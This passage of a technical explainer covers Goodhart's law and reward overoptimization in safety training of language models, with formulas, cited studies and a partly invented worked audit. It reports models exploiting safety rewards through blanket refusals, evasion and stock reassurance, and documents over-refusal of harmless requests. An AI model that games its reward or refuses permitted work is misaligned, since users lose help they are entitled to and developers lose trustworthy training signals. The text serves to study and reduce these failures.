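Overoptimization can make a model worse even when it has enough capacity and suitable training data. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. A later and better-known version holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. A low toxicity score, for example, is good evidence that an ordinary web comment is harmless, but weaker evidence that text is harmless when it comes from a model trained to get low scores.

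### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, each of which can affect a harm metric:

- Regressional: selecting for a good score also selects for errors in the score. If a filter draws several outputs and returns the one with the lowest toxicity score, that output is probably less toxic than average, but the classifier has probably also underestimated its toxicity.
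- Extremal: extreme scores occur in unusual conditions, where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. A classifier that works on ordinary comments may fail on the output of a heavily detoxified model, where human raters judged most of what Perspective still flagged to be harmless.
- Causal: the developer changes something that accompanies the goal but doesn't produce it. Harmless comments tend to be polite, so training a model to be polite lowers its toxicity score, but a polite stereotype is still a stereotype.
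- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the metric. A user who wants to post abuse can misspell a slur until the guardrail lets it through.

### How much of a high score is error

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Let a higher score mean a safer output, and suppose that

score = true value + error

where the true value and the error are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and the same variance. If an output scores 4, its true value and its error must add up to 4. The two have identical distributions, so neither is likely to be the larger part, and each is 2 on average. The expected true value is therefore 2, half of what the score suggests. For other variances, the formula is

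expected true value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

If the error has three times the variance of the true value, an output that scores 4 has an expected true value of 1.

A developer who knows the variances can correct for this by discounting high scores, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional variant as the easiest to beat. But if every output gets the same discount, the same output still ranks first.

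This kind of error exaggerates progress but doesn't reverse it. In the first example, an output that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3, which is still better than 2. If the true value falls while the score rises, something else must be causing the fall, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Very large errors may be more common than a normal distribution predicts. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the case where errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true value. In that case, the score and the true value are negatively correlated among the highest scores. The score may also leave out something people care about.

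### When improving some attributes lowers the others

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which optimizing an incomplete score must eventually do damage. Their model makes five assumptions:

- People value L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
- Resources are limited. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that rises with every attribute.
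- Each attribute has a minimum value.
- The proxy depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it includes.
- Optimization continues until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

They first prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimizer could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the state couldn't have been final.

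This alone doesn't prove that people end up worse off, because the omitted attributes may not matter much. The second theorem shows that full optimization pushes utility below any chosen level, however low, for every incomplete proxy the developer could pick, if two further conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or below that level of utility. (Formally, the set of possible states with at least that utility is compact.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

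Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommender system, but their formulas can also describe a language model. Suppose that people value four attributes equally: freedom from insults, freedom from threats, skill with AAE, and useful answers about minority groups. No attribute can fall below 0, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The harm score measures only the first two attributes.

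| Stage | Insults | Threats | AAE | Useful answers | Harm score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Full optimization | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true total rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.1, while the harm score rises throughout. The losses in AAE and useful answers are displaced harm.

Whether the theorem applies to a real model depends mostly on the resource constraint. A model with unused capacity can become safer without losing anything, as Qwen-2.5-7B's low rates of both over-refusal and harmful compliance suggest. The theorem describes where unlimited optimization ends, so it doesn't predict what a short training run will do. It also assumes that giving up an omitted attribute always allows a model to improve on the measured ones, but forgetting AAE might not help a model avoid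 threats.

The theorem understates the problem with toxicity classifiers in another respect. It assumes that the proxy ignores the omitted attributes, but a classifier that gives AAE high toxicity scores rewards a model for avoiding AAE, even when resources are plentiful.

### How selection amplifies a classifier's bias

Choosing the best of several outputs can turn a biased ranking into near-total exclusion of a group. Suppose that one sample in ten mentions the group, and that the classifier always ranks these samples worst. The best of two samples mentions the group only if both do, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. For the best of four, the probability is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. Xu's team's output filter chose from ten samples, which would reduce the probability to one in ten billion.

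Real classifiers are less consistent. Suppose instead that when only one of two samples mentions the group, the classifier prefers the one without the mention 60% of the time. Both samples mention the group 1% of the time, and exactly one does 18% of the time. The best of two then mentions the group in 1% + 0.4 × 18% = 8.2% of cases, down from 10%. The loss is smaller, but it still occurs with only two samples to choose from.

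### Measuring overoptimization

To study how much optimization is too much, researchers need a measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If Q(x) is the probability of output x in the original model and P(x) is its probability in the optimized model, then

KL = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. If the original model refuses a request 20% of the time and the optimized one refuses it 50% of the time, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.22. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Choosing the best of n samples has a KL divergence of

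ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 0.19 nats for two samples, 0.64 for four and 5.9 for a thousand.

Gao's team used this measure to trace how optimization first helps and then hurts. Asking people to rate every stage of training would have cost too much, so the team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and called its output the "gold" score. The gold model compared pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models and checked how the gold score changed.

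With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the improvement in the gold score over the original model. α measures the early gains, and β measures how quickly they fade. Both must be fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, equivalent to taking the best of about 1,400 samples.

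The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 samples, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimization. A larger language model started out better and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in the early gains mainly to regressional effects and the later decline mainly to extremal ones. Their reward models scored general answers rather than harm, so the numbers don't carry over to a toxicity classifier. They also acknowledge a more basic limitation, that the gold score measures agreement with the labels rather than with what people want. If the gold model scored refusals above harmless answers, its curve could keep rising while over-refusal got worse.

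### How much optimization the data can support

Gao's team found that more comparisons helped, but didn't find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the spread of true rewards among possible responses, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two terms, raising K above the second one doesn't raise the limit.

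If p is 0.01 and a developer has 10,000 comparisons, the second term is ln 201 = 5.3, so allowing more than 5.3 nats of optimization gains nothing. With ten times as many comparisons, the useful budget grows to 7.6 nats, and the largest possible gain rises by only 20%. Each additional nat of useful optimization requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

This changes the practical lesson of Gao's curves, because a developer should increase the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons instead of using the same budget for every reward model. However, the formula gives only an upper limit, so it implies that gains level off but not that they then reverse.

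Aouad's team tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 99.0% for ln M and only 57.1% for M itself. Gains clearly grow very slowly with data, but the square root is less certain because ln M fits almost as well. The experiments reweighted or selected samples from a fixed model and used no human ratings, so the formula still needs testing in ordinary training.

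### Safety rewards that models satisfy by evasion

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic's researchers overoptimized models for harmlessness. They had a language model compare pairs of answers according to written principles, such as choosing the less harmful one, then trained a preference model on these judgements and used it as the reward. With too much training, the resulting assistants became overly harsh or added stock phrases to most answers to hostile prompts, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When someone asked whether white people were superior to other races, one model correctly said no, but then reassured the user of their worth and offered to listen.

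The researchers reported examples rather than rates, so it isn't clear how common these replies were. They reduced the problem by rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers, using 16 principles instead of one, and making the labels less certain. In one version of the method, they limited the label probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because near-certain labels led to more extreme answers.

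The same paper describes an older problem with evasion. For Anthropic's earlier assistant, crowd workers had chosen the more harmless of two answers, which was often the one that avoided the subject. In the new tests, workers were told to prefer an explanation to an evasion if both were equally harmless. By this standard, the older type of assistant became less harmless late in training. The researchers suspect that it was becoming more evasive because its reward model gave evasive answers higher scores. If so, the problem began with the labels, and further training made it more visible.

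Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report figures for a more extreme case in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward checked only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. Another also checked whether the answer contained keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model compared the outputs before and after reinforcement learning and judged whether the new ones exploited the reward.

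| Reward | Model size | Outputs that exploited the reward | Average change in quality (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form and refusal | 2 billion | 42.6% | −0.98 |
| Form and refusal | 32 billion | 18.3% | −0.64 |
| With answer keywords | 2 billion | 25.5% | +0.21 |
| With answer keywords | 32 billion | 11.9% | +0.22 |

Larger models still exploited the reward, but less often. The 32-billion-parameter model's outputs were worse than before reinforcement learning 54.9% of the time with the first reward and 26.4% of the time with answer keywords. Exploitation was also more common when the right decision was unclear, rising from 42.6% to 48.1% for the smallest model with the first reward.

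Like the before-and-after tests by Liu's team, these results are good evidence that a safety reward can cause over-refusal. But they don't follow Gao's curve. In the smallest model, quality fell steadily as the first reward rose, without improving first. In such a case, the developer has chosen the wrong reward, and less training would only limit the damage. The judge came from the same model family as the models it assessed, so human ratings might give different rates.

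A safety score can also reach its limit while training continues to change other behaviour. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) rewarded a model for safe answers to harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones. They also rewarded it for considering harmful ideas in its reasoning, hoping this would help it recognize harmful requests. Its answers soon stopped getting safer, but its reasoning kept getting more harmful, and its answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. The unusual reward for harmful reasoning probably caused this loss of helpfulness, so ordinary safety training may not have the same effect. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately made training more stable.

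*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's new safety reward, which penalizes unsafe output according to its severity and also gives credit for helpfulness, including safe alternatives to what the user requested. A model can no longer get the best reward by refusing everything. GPT-5, trained this way, was more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. The two models differ in other ways too, but the researchers also report improvements in controlled experiments.

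### Stopping early

If a model improves before it gets worse, the remedy is to stop training at the peak. To find the peak, a developer needs a separate measure of the real goal, such as regular human ratings of both safety and usefulness, because the harm score keeps improving after the model starts to get worse.

Stopping early also gives up possible improvement when further training would not have caused a decline. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained simple agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, with 30,400 combinations of settings and imperfect rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of these combinations.

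They explain the pattern geometrically. Each reward is a direction, and the possible behaviours form a shape with flat sides. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction improves both at first. Once the agent reaches a side, it can only move along it, and increasing the proxy reward further may reduce the true reward.

Karwowski's team used this to derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline. The rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards, and the guarantee fails if the real angle is larger. The rule is also cautious, losing between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment. A developer with a harm score would find it hard to estimate the angle without measuring the harms that the score omits.

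### Penalizing distance from the original model

Another common safeguard subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, as Faal's team did when training GPT-2. In Gao's experiments, this had much the same effect as stopping early. It kept the model closer to the original but did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

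Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the true value indefinitely.

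Suppose, for example, that a reward model mistakenly gives a score of 1,000 to some meaningless text that the original model writes once in a million tries. If training raises this to once in a hundred, the average score increases by about 10, while the KL divergence from the original model is only 0.08 nats. Now suppose another such text scores 100,000, and the original model writes it once in ten billion tries. Raising this to once in ten thousand also adds about 10 to the average score, but the divergence is only 0.0013 nats. With a heavy tail, there is always a more extreme text, so the model can get an arbitrarily high reward while staying almost identical to the original and becoming no more useful.

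Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. Toxicity scores can't have heavy tails because they lie between 0 and 1, and the team notes that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. But their reassuring result for errors without heavy tails assumes that the errors are independent of the true value, which they doubt is true in practice. A toxicity classifier's errors do depend on the text, since they are larger for some dialects and groups.

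### Ensembles, fresh labels and several metrics

Other remedies improve the score itself. One is an ensemble, which averages several reward models so that their errors partly cancel out. In the earlier example, an output that scored 4 had an expected true value of 2. If five models make independent errors of the same size, their average has a fifth of the error variance, and the expected true value of an output with an average score of 4 rises to 3.3. If half of the error variance is common to all five models, it rises only to 2.5, and if they all make the same errors, it stays at 2. Classifiers trained on Jigsaw's labels would probably share many of their errors about dialect. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and others whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" such exploitation.

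Fresh human labels address the extremal variant, because raters judge the kind of text that the model now writes. Gao's team estimated the benefit by assuming that a developer divides training into k equal stages and retrains the reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances d of the stages add up, the final gold score rises by

β × d × ln k

Four stages would therefore add 1.39 × β × d. The formula contains no α, so fresh labels don't reduce the regressional part of the error. Fresh labels also can't correct a mistake that raters keep making. New raters who also see AAE tweets without information about the speaker will probably misjudge the tweets as the earlier raters did.

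Using several metrics helps if they cover what the first one left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that a developer can keep improving the true total by changing the proxy often enough, provided that the optimizer doesn't waste resources. At each stage, the proxy should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the utility gained per unit of resources. In the example with four attributes, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. It starts at 0.5 for insults and threats and at 0.07 for the other two, so a toxicity score is a good target at first. Once all four attributes have reached 5, further effort on toxicity does more harm than good, and the developer should stop or measure something else.

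But adding an unreliable metric can increase exploitation. When Yao's team added a keyword check for whether answers described the image correctly, exploitation in the smallest model rose from 25.5% to 27.7%. On a separate task with charts, a check by a capable language model reduced exploitation. Goodhart's law still applies when there are several metrics, because the developer will usually combine them into a single target, which is still a proxy.

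### Biases that affect the first step of training

Limits on optimization work best when a score is reliable at first and becomes misleading later. A classifier's bias against a dialect or an identity term is different, because it affects the ranking of outputs from the start. Suppose that 10% of a model's outputs mention a group, and that their reward is 0.1 lower than that of the others for no good reason. Under a KL penalty with strength β (a different quantity from Gao's β), training to the optimum multiplies the odds of mentioning the group by exp(−0.1/β):

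| Penalty strength (β) | Share of outputs that mention the group |
|---|---|
| No training | 10.0% |
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% |
| 0.1 | 3.9% |

A stronger penalty reduces the loss, but no finite penalty removes it. It also weakens the useful effects of training, so reducing the bias means accepting a smaller safety improvement. Early stopping involves the same tradeoff. Xu's team saw the corresponding pattern with GeDi, where the gap between dialects kept growing as they strengthened the steering.

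A KL limit is also too coarse to detect this kind of loss. If nothing else about the outputs changes, reducing the group's share from 10% to 3.9% adds only 0.026 nats of KL divergence, and removing every mention adds −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats. Both are less than the 0.19 nats produced by choosing the better of two samples. A developer who allowed several nats, as in Gao's experiments, would have no reason to suspect from the KL divergence that the model had stopped mentioning the group.

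## How to tell the causes apart and choose a fix

A rise in false refusals about a group looks much the same whether it comes from biased labels, a shortcut, a lack of capacity or too much optimization. But a different change should reduce the harm in each case, so a developer can tell the causes apart by changing one part of the training, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the harm falls.

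### What each cause predicts

The table shows what should happen to a displaced harm if one cause accounts for all of it. An indirect test changes the measurement, not the model, so the last column describes what the test should reveal.

| Cause | Labels repaired | Contrasting harmless examples added | Model enlarged | Optimization weakened | Indirect tests used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier bias | Falls | Falls only if the biased score doesn't grade the new examples | Stays or rises | Falls but doesn't disappear | Harm wherever the classifier makes errors, such as in dialect |
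| Shortcut learning | Stays | Falls sharply | Stays | Falls, along with some of the safety gain | No harm once a paraphrase removes the cue |
| Suppression | Stays | Stays if the examples are direct questions | Stays | Open bias returns, implicit bias stays | Bias that direct questions miss |
| Limited capacity | Stays | Falls, but another skill gets worse | Falls | Falls | Losses in other rare skills |
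| Overoptimization | Falls or starts later | Stays unless the examples also correct the score | Stays | Falls, and the real goal improves | Independent measures get worse while the score improves |

Weakening the optimization should reduce almost any displaced harm, because a model that changes less has fewer side effects. A reduction alone is therefore weak evidence about which cause is responsible. The row for limited capacity covers only cases where the model lacks capacity, not cases where training overwrites old skills.

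Several causes can also act at once. Chen and colleagues traced over-refusal to the gradients that harmful and borderline prompts share, but they acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish this as the only cause.

### Swapping the identity

The easiest tests change only the prompts, not the model. In an identity swap, a developer changes only the group named in harmless requests and compares the refusal rates.

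The result of a swap test depends on which groups the developer compares. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models how a person with a given identity would classify a text, for example whether a Black person would call it offensive. They used 15 identities, three tasks and nine wordings. On average, the models refused 14.7% of the prompts about a Black person, 12.3% of those about a white person, at most 8.3% of those about an Asian person and 4.2% of those about an able-bodied person. The models therefore seem to react strongly to "Black" and "white" but less to other mentions of race. A developer who compared only the prompts about Black and able-bodied people could mistake this for a reaction to Black people in particular. One model, Qwen1.5-32B, refused 17.3% of the offensiveness prompts that named an identity and none of those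 that didn't. A swap test therefore needs to include a majority group and a version that names no group.

Identity also mattered less than the choice of model and task. Llama-2-13B refused 87.4% of the offensiveness prompts, and the newer Llama-3.2-3B refused 0.1%. The answer format could matter a lot too. Llama-3-8B refused 54.6% of these prompts when it could answer freely, compared with 23.5% across all three formats. Changing the format between two audits could easily hide or imitate the effect of a fix.

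The definition of a refusal is another source of error. Plaza-del-Arco's team searched for opening phrases such as "I cannot", which misses evasive answers. Haq and Saldías counted requests for clarification as refusals. They argue that the sentence openings were identical in every condition, so real confusion shouldn't cluster in the prompts where users stated an identity. This rules out the openings as the cause of the gap, but an introduction that mentions the user's race and job could also leave a model less sure what the user wants. Reporting outright refusals and evasions separately avoids having to decide whether the confusion is real.

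Developers can also swap groups in harmful requests. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* does this with templates such as a request for a joke that mocks a group. The model should refuse all of these requests, so a difference in refusal rates between groups means that it protects some groups better than others, not that it over-refuses.

A swap can show that a model reacts to a group's name, but either a biased classifier or a shortcut could cause that reaction. To tell them apart, the developer can run the same pairs of texts through the classifier or reward model that guided the training. If it gives a worse score to the version that the model refuses more often, the model may have learned the bias from it. If it scores both versions alike, the fine-tuning examples are a more likely source.

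### Paraphrasing the request

A paraphrase test changes the words of a prompt but keeps its meaning. If a model refuses to explain how to shoot a good portrait but explains how to take one, the word "shoot" probably triggered the refusal. If it refuses every version, the trigger is more likely to be the topic or the group.

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a set of about 10,000 prompts for this purpose, called ParaGuard. They took harmless prompts from three over-refusal benchmarks and generated paraphrases of each. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts. For every refusal, the team found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered, and calculated a confusion score:

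score = 0.4 × token drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Token drift measures how much the two prompts' tokens differ in meaning, according to the model's own representations. The other two terms compare how well the model predicts each prompt. Using a threshold of 0.75, the team classed 40.9% of Mistral's refusals as severely confused, but only 0.4% of Qwen's.

The hundredfold difference in rates greatly exaggerates the gap between the two models. The average scores were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, and the threshold lies just above Mistral's average, so a modest difference in scores produced a large difference in rates. The score also rises as the two prompts become less alike, whereas a test of near-identical requests should give higher scores to prompts that are more alike. The five neighbours could come from anywhere in the dataset, and even the paraphrases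 needed a sentence similarity of only 0.60, so some pairs probably differed in meaning.

The team also used toxicity and hate-speech classifiers to select the prompts, which could introduce the classifiers' bias into a test meant to detect that bias. A simpler approach would be to have people check that the paraphrases in each group mean the same thing, then measure the share of groups in which the model refuses some and answers others.

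Neither swaps nor paraphrases of direct questions can detect suppression, so the developer also needs indirect tests, run before and after safety training.

### Repairing labels and adding harmless examples

To test for classifier bias, a developer repairs the labels, retrains the classifier, and repeats the language model's training with the new scores. The repaired classifier has to remove the same amount of text as the original, because filtering less text could by itself reduce the harm.

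If repairing the labels barely reduces the harm, the repair may have been poor. The relabelling experiment by Zhou's team removed only about a third of the classifier's gap between Black and white authors. A developer should check how far the classifier's own errors fell before concluding that the labels didn't matter.

To test for a shortcut, a developer needs to add harmless training examples that contain the suspected cue. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compares 248 harmless examples, built from phrases in the harmful training prompts, with about 22,000 general instructions. Models trained with the general instructions still refused many harmless requests, while the 248 matched examples gave a much better balance of safety and usefulness. A developer who tried only the general instructions might wrongly rule out a shortcut.

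A successful result can also be misleading, because adding any helpful examples reduces the share of refusals in the training data. The comparison run should therefore include the same number of harmless examples without the cue.

Safety training may not have created the shortcut, even if contrasting examples reduce over-refusal in a well-controlled test. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces over-refusal to pretraining, during which a model learns to treat harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes as similar. When the model is later trained to refuse the harmful prompts, it also starts refusing the lookalikes. Contrasting examples would help whether the shortcut came from pretraining or safety training, so the distinction matters mainly to developers who want to prevent the problem earlier.

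Planting a shortcut on purpose gives more direct evidence. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal into a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale that explains the danger. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful prompts with rationales only. They then trained five more versions on the same prompts, each time adding the stock statement only to the roughly 51 prompts that contained one chosen word ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot").

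They then asked 50 harmless questions for each word. Each version complied less often with the questions for its target word than the version trained on rationales alone, by 6 to 24 percentage points. The largest drop was for "money", from 60% to 36%. But compliance with the money questions also fell to 42% in the four versions that targeted other words, so only 6 of the 24 points were specific to "money". Measured this way, the word-specific drop averaged 11 points across the five words. This is good evidence that a model can attach refusal to a single word, although one different answer changes a compliance rate by two points.

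### Enlarging the model

If a lack of capacity caused the harm, a larger model trained on the same data should show less of it. Kim and Kim's results for Qwen2.5 don't fit that prediction. After training on refusals with both a statement and a rationale, the versions with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters complied with 48%, 47% and 49% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Training on rationales alone raised compliance to 69% in the smallest model.

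Size did help Llama 3.1, where compliance rose from 40% with 8 billion parameters to 52% with 70 billion. But such a gain doesn't prove that the smaller model lacked capacity. A larger model has also learned more in pretraining and may understand the requests better, and the same number of training steps may change it by a different amount. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 65% with rationales alone, so it had enough capacity to beat the 52% that the 70-billion-parameter model reached with standard refusals.

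This suggests a test that takes less work. If any training method gives the small model both low over-refusal and good safety, a lack of capacity can't explain why other methods failed to.

### Why harm that grows with optimization doesn't prove overoptimization

Overoptimization predicts that harm grows as a developer optimizes harder, but other causes predict this too. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, produced such a pattern without optimizing any score. They averaged a model's internal activations over 32 prompts that it should refuse and over 32 harmless ones, and took the difference as a refusal direction r. They then added this direction to the activations x while the model answered:

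x′ = x + αr

The number α is the steering strength. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, steered with a direction derived from hate-speech requests and tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| Strength (α) | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 22% | 86% |
| 30 | 98% | 65% | 66.5% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Safety kept improving while overall accuracy fell, as a developer would expect from overoptimization, even though no learned score guided the change. Another model, WildGuard, only classified the finished answers as refusals or non-refusals.

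A simple threshold shows how this can happen. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activations reach 5 along the refusal direction r. One harmful prompt starts at 4 and a harmless one at 1. If r has length one, steering with strength α adds α to both. A strength of 2 brings them to 6 and 3, so the model refuses only the harmful prompt. A strength of 5 brings them to 9 and 6, so the model refuses both, even though the harmful prompt still scores higher. Real models process the activations further in later layers, so this is only a rough picture.

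Joad's team repeated the experiment with 11 directions, including some from requests that were merely incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Steering with any of them raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts to nearly 100%, although the wording differed. The model had already refused half of the harmless prompts before steering, so the figures are higher than they would be in ordinary use.

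Diagnosing overoptimization requires evidence that the score no longer reflects the real goal. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to providing it. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward kept rising, but human evaluators found the model better after 79 steps and much worse after 158. To check whether errors in the score were responsible, a developer could repeat the training with a more accurate score and stop at the same KL divergence from the original model. If the harm stays the same, the size of the change in the model is a better explanation than errors in the score.

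### Measuring the side effect per unit of improvement

Runs of different strength are easier to compare if the developer divides each side effect by the intended improvement. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, do this for ten broad human values, such as security, power and pleasure. They generated 264 everyday scenes and 29,568 actions that express or suppress a value. They then measured how strongly four models endorsed the actions before and after an intervention, which was a steering prompt, supervised fine-tuning or preference training (DPO). If the intervention targets value v, the side effect on value w is

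deviation(w) = average change in w / |average change in v|

The same ratio can be used for a harm metric. Suppose training raises a safety score by 0.20 and lowers a score for useful answers about a group by 0.05. The ratio is −0.25. If the changes halfway through training were 0.10 and −0.025, the ratio was already −0.25, so the harm has grown in proportion to the improvement. If the ratio was only −0.05 at the halfway point, the second half of training did more harm for each point of safety gained, which fits overoptimization better. However, the ratio also grows in size when the safety score reaches its maximum and training continues to change other behaviour.

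The tax itself measures whether values move together. Chen and Shen calculate the rank correlation R between the changes in each pair of values across the samples, and combine the correlations into one number:

nVAT = √(sum of all R²) / √10

The reported nVAT scores range from about 0.09 to 0.16. If the sum covers the 90 ordered pairs of different values, dividing nVAT by 3 gives the typical size of a correlation. An nVAT of 0.12 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.04, so the values moved together very weakly. Chen and Shen describe the movement as structured, but they didn't measure how much correlation appears when nobody intervenes.

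The measure also counts good and bad changes alike. If training a model to value security also made it more helpful, the tax would rise. The tax can still reveal differences that the target score misses. When Chen and Shen trained Qwen3-4B on the value of stimulation, fine-tuning produced an average gain of 0.253 and DPO only 0.081, with almost the same nVAT (0.110 and 0.111). For a developer worried about displaced harm, the deviations are more useful than the tax because they show which value changed and in which direction.

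### A worked audit

Suppose a developer tests a model on 500 harmless requests about one group. The figures below are invented. Each of the last four runs changes one thing about the standard safety training.

| Run | False refusals | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 2% | – |
| Standard safety training | 12% | – |
| Repaired labels | 11% | 1 |
| Contrasting examples | 4% | 8 |
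| Larger model | 9% | 3 |
| Half the training | 8% | 4 |

Safety training raised the false refusal rate by 10 points, and adding contrasting examples lowered it by eight. This is evidence that a shortcut was the main cause, provided that the same number of unrelated harmless examples would have lowered the rate much less.

The other results are weaker because, with 500 requests per run, the difference between two rates near 10% has a margin of error of about four points. The effects of repaired labels and the larger model could both be due to chance. Giving every model the same requests and comparing their answers to each one may narrow the margin, but the developer should also repeat the training, because two runs with the same settings can differ.

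The one-point reduction doesn't show that label errors contribute little to the harm, either. If the repair corrected only a third of the errors, and the harm is proportional to the number of errors, a complete repair would remove about three points.

Halving the training would weaken both a shortcut and overoptimization, so the developer needs to check safety to tell them apart. If the model now complies with 5% of harmful requests instead of 1%, less training has only replaced needless refusals with harmful compliance. If human raters find the model just as safe after half the training, the second half added refusals without improving safety, and stopping earlier is a good idea whatever the cause.

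The developer should also run the test on other groups. If false refusals rose from 2% to 12% for all of them too, the model has become too cautious in general, and the explanation shouldn't be specific to this group.

The four reductions add up to 16 points, although training added only 10. This isn't a contradiction, because two fixes can remove the same refusals. A shortcut needs both a misleading cue and enough training to learn it, so removing either one helps. Suppose that each fix leaves a fixed fraction of the added harm. Contrasting examples leave 2 of the 10 points, or 0.2, and half the training leaves 6, or 0.6. Together they leave

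10 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points

The false refusal rate would be 3.2%. Adding the two reductions would predict 0%, which is lower than before safety training, and adding all four would predict an impossible −4%. Because the reductions can't be added, the developer also can't divide the 10 points into shares and attribute 80% of the harm to the shortcut.

### Testing the causes in combination

To find out how the causes interact, a developer has to run a factorial experiment, which changes them in every combination. Two versions each of the labels, the examples, the model size and the amount of training make 16 combinations. Training each one three times, to measure chance variation, takes 48 runs. The developer can check for suppression by giving every finished model both direct and indirect tests, so it doesn't need a factor of its own.

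Runs that leave out the contrasting examples should include the same number of unrelated harmless examples instead. Each run should train to a set KL divergence from the starting model rather than for a set number of steps, because the same number of steps may change a large model and a small one by different amounts. Every model also needs tests of safety and general ability, because otherwise a fix could appear to work by making the model less safe.

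An interaction is the difference between a fix's effect in one setting and its effect in another. In the worked audit, contrasting examples reduce false refusals by 8 points after full training (12% to 4%) but would reduce them by only 4.8 points after half the training (8% to 3.2%). The interaction is 3.2 points on this scale but zero on a proportional scale, because the examples remove 80% of the added harm both times. The developer should therefore decide in advance which scale to use.

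No published study appears to have run the whole experiment, but Kim and Kim ran part of it. They varied both the form of refusal and the number of safety examples, from 256 to 2,048, in four models. The table shows the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that each model answered with the smallest and largest amounts of safety data.
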